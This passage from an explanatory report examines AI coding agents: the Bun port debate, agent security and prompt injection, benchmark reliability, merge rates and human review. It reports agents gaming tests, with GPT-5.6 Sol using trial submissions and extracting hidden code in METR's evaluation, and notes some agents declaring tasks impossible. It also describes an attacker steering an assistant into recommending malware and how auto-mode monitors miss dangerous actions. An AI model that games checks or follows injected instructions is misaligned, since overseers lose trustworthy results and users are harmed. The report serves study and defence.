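Experienced maintainers can see problems that tests don't catch, as a dispute between Bun and Zig shows. Bun's developers kept their own modified copy of Zig, and a change they made to it allowed Bun to compile four times faster. They said they had no plans to offer it to Zig because of the AI ban. A Zig developer replied that the project wouldn't have accepted that version anyway. Zig's team had long planned a feature of this kind, but they first needed to settle its consequences for the design of the language. The change did what Bun wanted, and only someone who knew Zig's plans could see what was wrong with it.

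Bun's practice is almost the reverse of Zig's, but people still read some of the changes. A program continuously feeds odd input to parts of Bun and passes any failure to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix. Sumner says humans review these pull requests, which numbered about 15 by July. Fifteen small fixes are much easier to read than a million lines, so the two projects differ most over changes too big for anyone to read.

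The remaining argument is about responsibility. When a release loses a customer's data, someone has to explain what happened and decide how to prevent it from happening again, and an agent whose session has ended can't help. Sumner accepted responsibility in one sense, by merging the port under his own name and publishing its faults. People who insist on understanding the code also want whoever merges a change to be able to explain why it works.

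Kelley accepts that this approach rules out using agents to make changes faster than people can absorb them. He argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending many hours on them, and gives the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as an example. Sumner says the realistic alternative to his port is fixing the same kinds of bug one at a time forever. Which of them is right depends partly on how much time a team has.

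### Limit what the agent can reach

Both positions concern the finished code, but an agent with the developer's own access can do harm while it is still working. For example, it could send a password to a stranger, and even a careful review of its pull request afterward would come too late.

In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), Rod Trent argues that developers should treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer, not as a trusted co-pilot. He cites a break-in that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a live session with a coding assistant at a software company and, without having to break the model itself, got it to recommend a package containing malware. Once somebody had installed the package, the malware stole access keys and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100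 of the company's repositories.

The theory behind this view is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler that had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and also Tymshare's billing records. The compiler let customers name a file for optional output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the output.

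The mistake in this story is hard to find, because the compiler needed permission to write its statistics and customers needed to choose where their output went. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each, and couldn't keep the two sets of permissions separate. It used Tymshare's permission to carry out a customer's request. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

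Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name and the right to use it in a single token, called a capability. A customer who wanted output saved to a file would give the compiler a capability for that file. Since the customer had none for the billing records, he couldn't have directed the compiler to them, and the compiler wouldn't have needed to judge whether his request was proper.

A coding agent is a deputy in the same position. It has the developer's permissions and reads text from the developer, colleagues and strangers on the internet. The confusion is worse with a language model because the harness puts everything into one prompt, and the model has no reliable record of who asked for what. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Researchers can train models to give more weight to some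 parts of the prompt, or mark which parts are only data, but the agency sees these as attempts to impose a distinction that doesn't exist in the underlying technology. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't carry over to language models.

A specialist at the agency, identified only as David C in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. Engineers can still apply something like Hardy's remedy outside the model, for instance by giving an agent an access key that works for only one repository.

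Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for when an agent is open to theft. It needs three things at once:

- access to private data, such as the customer database on the developer's machine;
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written, such as a web page about time zones;
- a way to send data out, which can be as little as loading an image from an address that the attacker controls.

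Theft of this kind requires all three, so removing any one prevents it, however readily the model follows malicious instructions. The agent adding a time-zone field needs to know how the company's customer records are laid out, but it doesn't need real customer data. A developer who gives it invented records and no working passwords can let it read anything.

Willison prefers this to products that try to recognise malicious text, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter blocks 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 attempts. A filter that blocks 99% reduces this to 18%, but the chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who repeats a failed trick may get nowhere, while one who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.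 Either way, a company learns little from testing a filter on a fixed list of attacks about how it will perform against someone who can write new ones.

The test covers only data theft. Tymshare lost its billing records even though no data was stolen. An agent with no internet connection can still delete a folder or, on a stranger's instructions, write a weakness into the code. A team still has to rely on tests and reviewers to catch that weakness before it reaches users.

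Anthropic disputes that models will always be this easy to trick. In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code customers, it published a commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts with planted instructions succeeded against its latest models. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, writes that he would love to believe it. He agrees that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts any version of it could stop an agent from following a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions when those instructions install something malicious. If the model can't recognize such instructions as malicious, he would rather the agent had no access to anything worth stealing.

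### Where they agree and where they part

None of these people thinks agents are useless. Kelley admits he didn't believe the technology could manage the port until Sumner did it. Cro would reject an AI-written change even if it were perfect. Willison called the port a fascinating case study and has written that he gets "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible, though the risks trouble him.

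None of the three sides defends giving an agent a one-sentence instruction and merging the result unchecked. Sumner wouldn't let an agent review its own code, the critics of the port want a person to review the code, and Willison doesn't want safety to depend on any model's judgement.

Sumner even found that instructions alone couldn't control his agents. Early on, some of them ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, and he solved this by telling them not to. Later, the agents had to run tests that could use up the machine's memory or start 10,000 processes. Sumner said this needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Trent and Willison recommend the same solution, although no attacker was involved in Sumner's case.

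Developers can therefore hand over whole tasks and still be strict about access, by letting agents work freely in an environment where they can do little damage.

The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts:

- **Can agents do good work across many files when there is no finished program to copy?** Dix expects them to, wherever people can build a way to verify the result. Kelley and Liu doubt that passing tests is enough to show it.
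- **Do people who read a change find the faults that tests miss?** The case for understanding every change is much weaker if tired reviewers approve most of what they see. If they do catch serious faults, Sumner's method gives something up.
- **Who notices when the request itself is wrong?** The agent's own tests won't show it, and a reviewer will notice only if she knows what the request should have been.
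- **What happens when the user is the one who means harm?** All three positions more or less assume an honest developer. Limits on access do little to stop someone from misusing access that is rightfully hers, so much depends on whether the model refuses.
- **Can a model learn to ignore instructions from strangers?** Anthropic's results suggest that it can, or nearly. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks the weakness may never go away entirely.
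- **Do limits on access hold, and how much can an agent still do within them?** An agent that can reach nothing is safe, but it can't look up how to store a time zone.
- **Does anyone need to understand code that works?** Evidence can settle this only in part, because it depends on how long the code has to last and on what a team owes the people who rely on it.

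## Can they do multi-file work to a maintainer's standard?

When Sumner's agents ported Bun, they had a finished program to copy. Most software work doesn't start with one. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also want code that does more than pass tests: it should fit the rest of the project and be easy for others to change later. Researchers have a lot of evidence on whether agents' code passes tests, but much less on whether it meets the maintainers' other requirements.

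### How a repository benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models, and a repository benchmark takes its problems from the history of real projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The researchers looked for consecutive versions of a project where the later one fixed a fault or added a feature. They wrote a description of the change and gave it to the agent with the older version. They withheld the programmers' solution and the tests that came with it.

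Once the agent finishes, the researchers run the hidden tests. Some failed on the old version and should now pass if the agent did what the description asked. Others passed before and should still pass if the agent didn't break anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

One problem comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The site took details of new books mainly from Amazon and one other database, and its developers wanted to add Google Books as a fallback. The change affects at least four files, including a list of accepted sources, the server that looks books up and a script that imports them in bulk. An agent that wrote a correct Google lookup but left Google off the list would still fail, because the import code would ignore the lookup's results.

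SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. The programmers' own solutions averaged 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, so a typical problem is slightly smaller than the time-zone change. Each problem's description includes detailed requirements and the names that the tests use for new functions. When the researchers left these out, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Some of the solutions that failed may have worked but used different function names from those in the tests.

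### What the scores are worth

The best score on Scale AI's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

The real improvement was probably smaller. The 23.3% matches a score Scale AI reported for GPT-5 on medium effort, with a limit of $2 per problem. Without that limit, GPT-5 on high effort scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. A rise from about 44% to 80% is still very fast.

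The same OpenAI page reports an audit of the public problems. An automated filter picked out 286 that looked faulty. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, software engineers reviewed the same 286, five to a problem, and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set is broken. Some tests required details missing from the description. Some descriptions left out a requirement or misled the agent. Other tests checked so little that unfinished work could pass.

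If 30% of the problems are broken, an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the broken ones would score 70%. To score 80.3%, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed an unfair test's unstated requirements, passed a weak test with a wrong solution, or seen the answer in training. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and adding or subtracting 30% would not correct it. The share of broken problems could also be higher than 30%, because OpenAI closely reviewed only the problems its filter had flagged.

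OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only that February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It was dropping the older SWE-bench Verified because there were problems with the tests and models had trained on some of the answers. The page's Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), reports that OpenAI examined problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the July audit.

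Agents can also look up the answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a new model whose developers altered SWE-Bench Pro's test environment to stop agents from reading the solution in the project's recorded history. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. That is good evidence that OpenAI reported the scores accurately, but it doesn't fix the benchmark's problems.

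Scale AI also bought private code from startups, which models are much less likely to have seen. On 276 problems based on that code, the best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 17.8%, and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. GPT-5 scored ten points lower than on the public problems if the $2 limit applied to both sets, and 26 points lower if it applied to neither. These models are more than a year old, so the gap between public and private code is more informative than the scores.

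Success also fell sharply as the number of files rose. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the problems that involved ten or more files, but there were only 20 to 30 of these. The $2 limit that Scale AI set may account for part of the decline, because reading and editing more files costs more.

### When the project keeps growing

SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a clean copy of the project for every problem, but in a real project each month's work builds on the previous month's, including its mistakes.

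*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 98 milestones rebuilt from part of the history of seven open-source projects. Each milestone is a piece of work with a single purpose, and changes 27.4 files on average. In one set of runs, an agent started each milestone from the correct code that the project's own programmers had written. In the other, it built on its own earlier work, and nobody repaired its mistakes between milestones.

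Leading models scored over 80% when they started from correct code, but at most 38% when they built on code they had written themselves. On scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

The 38% is a score that combines recall and precision, not the share of milestones that the agent completed. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent got to pass. Precision is (*f* + 1) / (*f* + *b* + 1), where *f* is the number of new tests the agent fixed and *b* is the number of old tests it broke. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either one is low.

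Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests for a milestone (about the average number) but breaks 170 of the 6,218 old ones. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/188, or just under 10%, and its score is 17%. One bad line in a function that the whole program uses could break that many tests. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean a lot of bad code, although no maintainer would merge a change that broke 170 tests.

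The researchers also counted how many milestones an agent fully completed, meaning that all new tests passed and no existing tests broke. The best result was 13.4% of milestones, and most of those were early ones that depended on little else. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate as the projects went on, but they damaged existing features faster than they repaired them. Agents that explored the code first and tested their work methodically lasted longer.

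*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from an empty folder, so that every early design decision was their own. One of its 36 problems is to write a program that searches code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches by structure, automatic corrections and then another three languages. An agent that writes the first version entirely around Python will have to rewrite much of it twice.

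No agent completed any of the 36 problems without failing a test at some stage. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Leaving out tests carried over from earlier stages raises that to 28.1%. It passed the core tests, which cover only behaviour that the instructions state or show, at 66.8% of stages. So it usually got the main feature working, but often missed an unusual case or broke something that had worked before. The conditions were harsher than in most real work, because the agents never saw the test results and started each stage with no memory of the last conversation.

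The code also became harder to work with. Programmers measure a function's complexity by counting the separate paths through it, so each "if" adds one. Orlanski and colleagues multiplied this count by the square root of the function's length in lines. They defined erosion as the share of a program's total that comes from functions with a count above ten. For example, if a program has one 100-line function with a count of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a count of four each, the large function contributes 20 × √100, or 200. Each small one contributes 4 × √25, or 20, for a combined 200, so erosion is 50%.

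Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and wordiness, the share of code that is repetitive or padded, rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 Python projects on GitHub. The wordiness comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the researchers chose many of the patterns they counted as wordy after seeing agents produce them. But the human projects also got worse less often and more slowly. Asking agents for clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline that followed.

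In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent could finish in one go. They set 20 tasks that would each take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. One was to port Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, from Go to Rust. Another was to build a working copy of Slack, the office chat service. They tried 13 combinations of agent and model five times on every task, and none reached a 30% success rate. Agents often failed to check their own work properly, stopped too early or declared the task impossible.

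These results don't contradict the Bun port, because the agents in SWE-Marathon had two to ten hours and nobody to correct them, while Sumner supervised his for 11 days. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had a successor to GPT-5.5 ready within the month. Current models would probably do better, but these benchmarks can't show by how much.

### Ten steps at 95% each

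Long tasks are hard partly because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a task has ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right. For 20 steps, the chance is about 36%. An agent that seems very reliable on small jobs can therefore fail often on large ones.

This assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, which is wrong for any agent that runs tests and reads the results. If it gets a step right with probability *p*, and notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the step ends up right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* at 95% and *r* at 80%, that is 99%, and all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% if the agent repaired none of its mistakes.

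The number of mistakes an agent can catch depends on what it can check its work against. In the time-zone example, the agent noticed the problem with blanks because tests failed. If it had stored time zones as hours from Greenwich, no test would have failed, and it would have kept building on the mistake.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands 5% of requests completely and carries out the rest perfectly. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but the agent also completes all ten steps 95% of the time. A mistake that nobody repairs can also make later steps harder, as it did in SWE-Milestone. If the chance of success starts at 95% and drops by one point at each step, the agent completes all ten only 37% of the time. So the same success rate on the first step can lead to very different results, depending on how errors spread and whether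 the agent finds them.

### Passing the tests and being merged

Tests don't measure whether a maintainer would want the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had made in runs on SWE-bench Verified. Most of these had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

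The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had already merged all of them. METR used this figure to measure how inconsistent reviewing is and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing changes were still not good enough to merge. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good change from an agent as from a person, which seems reasonable when they don't know which is which.

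Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. An agent could probably fix these problems if someone pointed them out. The more serious rejections were for changes that broke other code or passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults.

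METR's study is the best direct evidence on what maintainers will accept, but its changes were also far smaller than the ones developers now hand over. The human solutions averaged about 17 lines, less than a sixth of the SWE-Bench Pro average. Maintainers have more to object to in a 20-file change, so they might well reject large changes more often, but the study can't confirm this.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

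GitHub keeps a public record of maintainers' decisions on agents' work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests from five agents, about twice as many as its first version, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Most later studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks).

The type of task makes a large difference. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives these acceptance rates:

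| Type of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

Agents may be better at well-defined chores, or maintainers may review documentation changes less closely. Either way, a high overall acceptance rate partly reflects easy work. The row for features is the most relevant to multi-file work, and maintainers rejected or left unmerged about a third of those changes.

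Comparisons between agents are much less reliable. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Codex first, with Cursor at 67%, Claude Code at 66% and Copilot at 45%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* also puts Codex well ahead of Copilot, but at 77.9% to 68.0%. Both papers used AIDev, though they may have treated unfinished pull requests or averaged across task types differently. The 23-point difference between their figures for Copilot is a good reason not to rank the agents.

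The agents also submit work to GitHub in different ways. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Copilot takes a problem a maintainer has assigned it and opens the pull request itself. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open theirs through the developer's own account. A developer using one of those three may discard a poor result before it becomes a pull request, in which case AIDev never counts it. A poor result from Copilot is more likely to become a rejected pull request. The sample sizes are very uneven too, with 21,799 pull requests from Codex and 459 from Claude Code.

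Acceptance rates vary widely between groups of pull requests. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), most of them without revision. In projects with at least 500 stars, maintainers merged 6,774 of the 11,048 agent pull requests they had closed (61%), according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Projects rejected bug fixes more often, turning down 1,497 of 3,225 (46.4%) from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

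*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Claude Code's pull requests were also merged less often than those the same developers had written themselves for the same projects. The second comparison is more useful because a maintainer's trust in a contributor should be the same in both cases. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. But many were rejected because a reviewer abandoned them or they duplicated other work, so acceptance depends on maintainers' attention as well as the quality of the code.

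A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of the agent pull requests in the subset had a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. Presumably many developers were merging their own agent's work into their own project. The subset also ends in July 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since.

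### Speed and quality over several months

A project can merge good-looking changes for months and still become harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. Cursor rules files identified these projects and showed roughly when each one adopted the tool. The study compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such files, measuring how the two groups diverged after the adoption date.

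Projects that adopted an AI coding assistant added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they otherwise would have. The gain was gone after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, code complexity rose by 42%, and neither went back down.

Most of this came from having more code. A program twice as long will usually produce more warnings, even if each line is as good as before. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. Maintainers still have to look after the extra code, but the study is weaker evidence that Cursor made individual lines worse.

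More complex code slowed later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed, and it had risen by less than 50%. They suspect the extra speed faded because many developers were enthusiastic at first, then grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still updating Cursor's rules files, projects kept some of the extra speed, and warnings and complexity rose more.

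Counting added lines is a crude measure of speed, since wordy code counts as fast work. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors. They adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new or didn't yet exist, so some of these results apply to an earlier kind of assistant.

METR measured speed more directly in early 2025. It had experienced open-source developers list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR has since suggested that its study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half of the agent's working code isn't fit to merge, somebody has to spend time improving it.

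The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

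METR considers the data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 on his own. Such tasks would have shown the largest time savings, so the trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

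A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates how much the missing tasks could matter. It puts the overall time saving at 6%, but finds savings of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the overall figure rises to 20%. METR itself thinks AI was probably saving these developers time by early 2026, but won't say how much.

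### When agents game the tests

Most of this evidence relies on tests, and an agent can pass a test without doing the work. This became a serious measurement problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a trial submission to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

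The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

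The problem affects more than one model. Desai and colleagues found signs of cheating in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs in SWE-Marathon. That figure includes unsuccessful attempts and relies partly on another model's judgement of what the agents were doing. The researchers had designed their tasks to make cheating difficult and had used an agent to look for loopholes beforehand.

An agent can cheat more easily on an ordinary project than on a benchmark, because the project's tests are in the repository, where the agent can read and usually change them. A team that wants to rely on tests can keep some where the agent can't reach them, as benchmark designers do.

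### What would settle the question

METR's study of maintainers comes closest to the right design, and researchers could extend it to larger work. They would need changes that span many files, from private projects whose code no model has been trained on. Agents and experienced engineers would each make the same changes from the same descriptions and could revise them after comments. Maintainers would then decide whether to merge each change without knowing who wrote it. The researchers would also record all the time people spent on the agents' changes, including time spent describing and correcting the work.

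This would take a large sample. If maintainers accepted 70% of the engineers' changes and 60% of the agents', a study would need roughly 350 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At an hour per change, one maintainer would need more than four months to review them all, and a newer model would probably be available by then.

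The researchers would also have to return to the code a year later to count the faults that users had found and the changes the team had undone. A harder but more important test would be to ask engineers who hadn't seen the code to add a feature to it, and compare how long they took with each group's version. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) takes a step toward long-term study by collecting closed pull requests, merged and rejected, from 539 Python projects and following agents' activity in them over time. But public records like these can't show what the projects would have been like without agents.

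## Does human review catch the mistakes?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, so a careful reviewer can find faults that tests miss. But those changes were short, and the maintainers' task was to judge them. A developer at work has a deadline and other pull requests waiting, and may review less carefully.

A developer can check an agent by answering its permission prompts while it works, or by reviewing the whole change before merging it. Each check is better at catching different mistakes. When a prompt appears, the developer can stop the agent from running a time-zone migration on the live database. A reviewer has a better chance of spotting in the finished change that the agent decided to let customers have no time zone, which is easy to miss in a string of harmless-looking edits.

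### Approving an agent's steps

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose one prompt in 500 asks for something dangerous. A developer who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.8% of them, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. These rates are too close to tell the two developers apart. It would help to know what shares of dangerous and safe commands people refuse, how long they look before clicking, and whether they become less careful as they see more prompts.

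Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests they do read some of what it shows them. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Two competent developers may well want different designs for the time-zone form, while hardly anyone objects to running the tests.

The company's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

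This looks like habit, although the setting may exaggerate it. The testers were in a practice environment, where a bad command could not hurt anything they cared about, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and people who had reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers all along. Anthropic also has a product to promote as the alternative. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would approve nearly half of them.

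Many developers had already stopped answering some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with checks by a second model. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without approval. It sends riskier actions, such as most terminal commands, to the second model, which does a quick check, then a slower one if the first finds a possible problem. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Cursor's Auto-review and Copilot's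 assisted permissions also use a second model.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

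Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that the prompts were already giving typical users little protection.

### Reviewing twice as many changes

Reviewing finished code is a different task, and the most detailed evidence on it comes from a company whose output doubled. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its lead author had also led the study of open-source projects that adopted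 Cursor.

By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The tools caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They consider this an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, put no limit on spending and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

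The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

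Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the 89% figure also holds for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment also rose, by roughly two thirds, so reviewers hadn't become lazy. An approval without a comment is as ambiguous as an accepted permission prompt, because the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong.

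None of this produced an obvious rise in faulty code. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, we might expect more to get through once people reviewed less. Perhaps reviewers had never caught many. But the AI reviewers may have caught them instead, the developers may have skipped review only for safe changes, or the models may have been writing better code by then. The study can't separate these explanations.

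Developers can also deal with a fault by repairing it rather than undoing the change, and a coding agent may make repair the quicker option. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall rose 1.8-fold. Without fault reports, they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because the data could look much the same over this period if quality were declining slowly.

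### Where the extra code waits

Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing code because of AI, and 42% said they spent more time correcting it. Those answers are from memory and don't show how much time the developers saved elsewhere.

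In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at what happens to the extra code developers write with AI tools. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Line completion alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding cloud agents brought it to 180%.

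The gains shrank at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers opened about 150% more pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software needs both code and human effort, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither can replace the other at all. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally (a simplification for this example), output is

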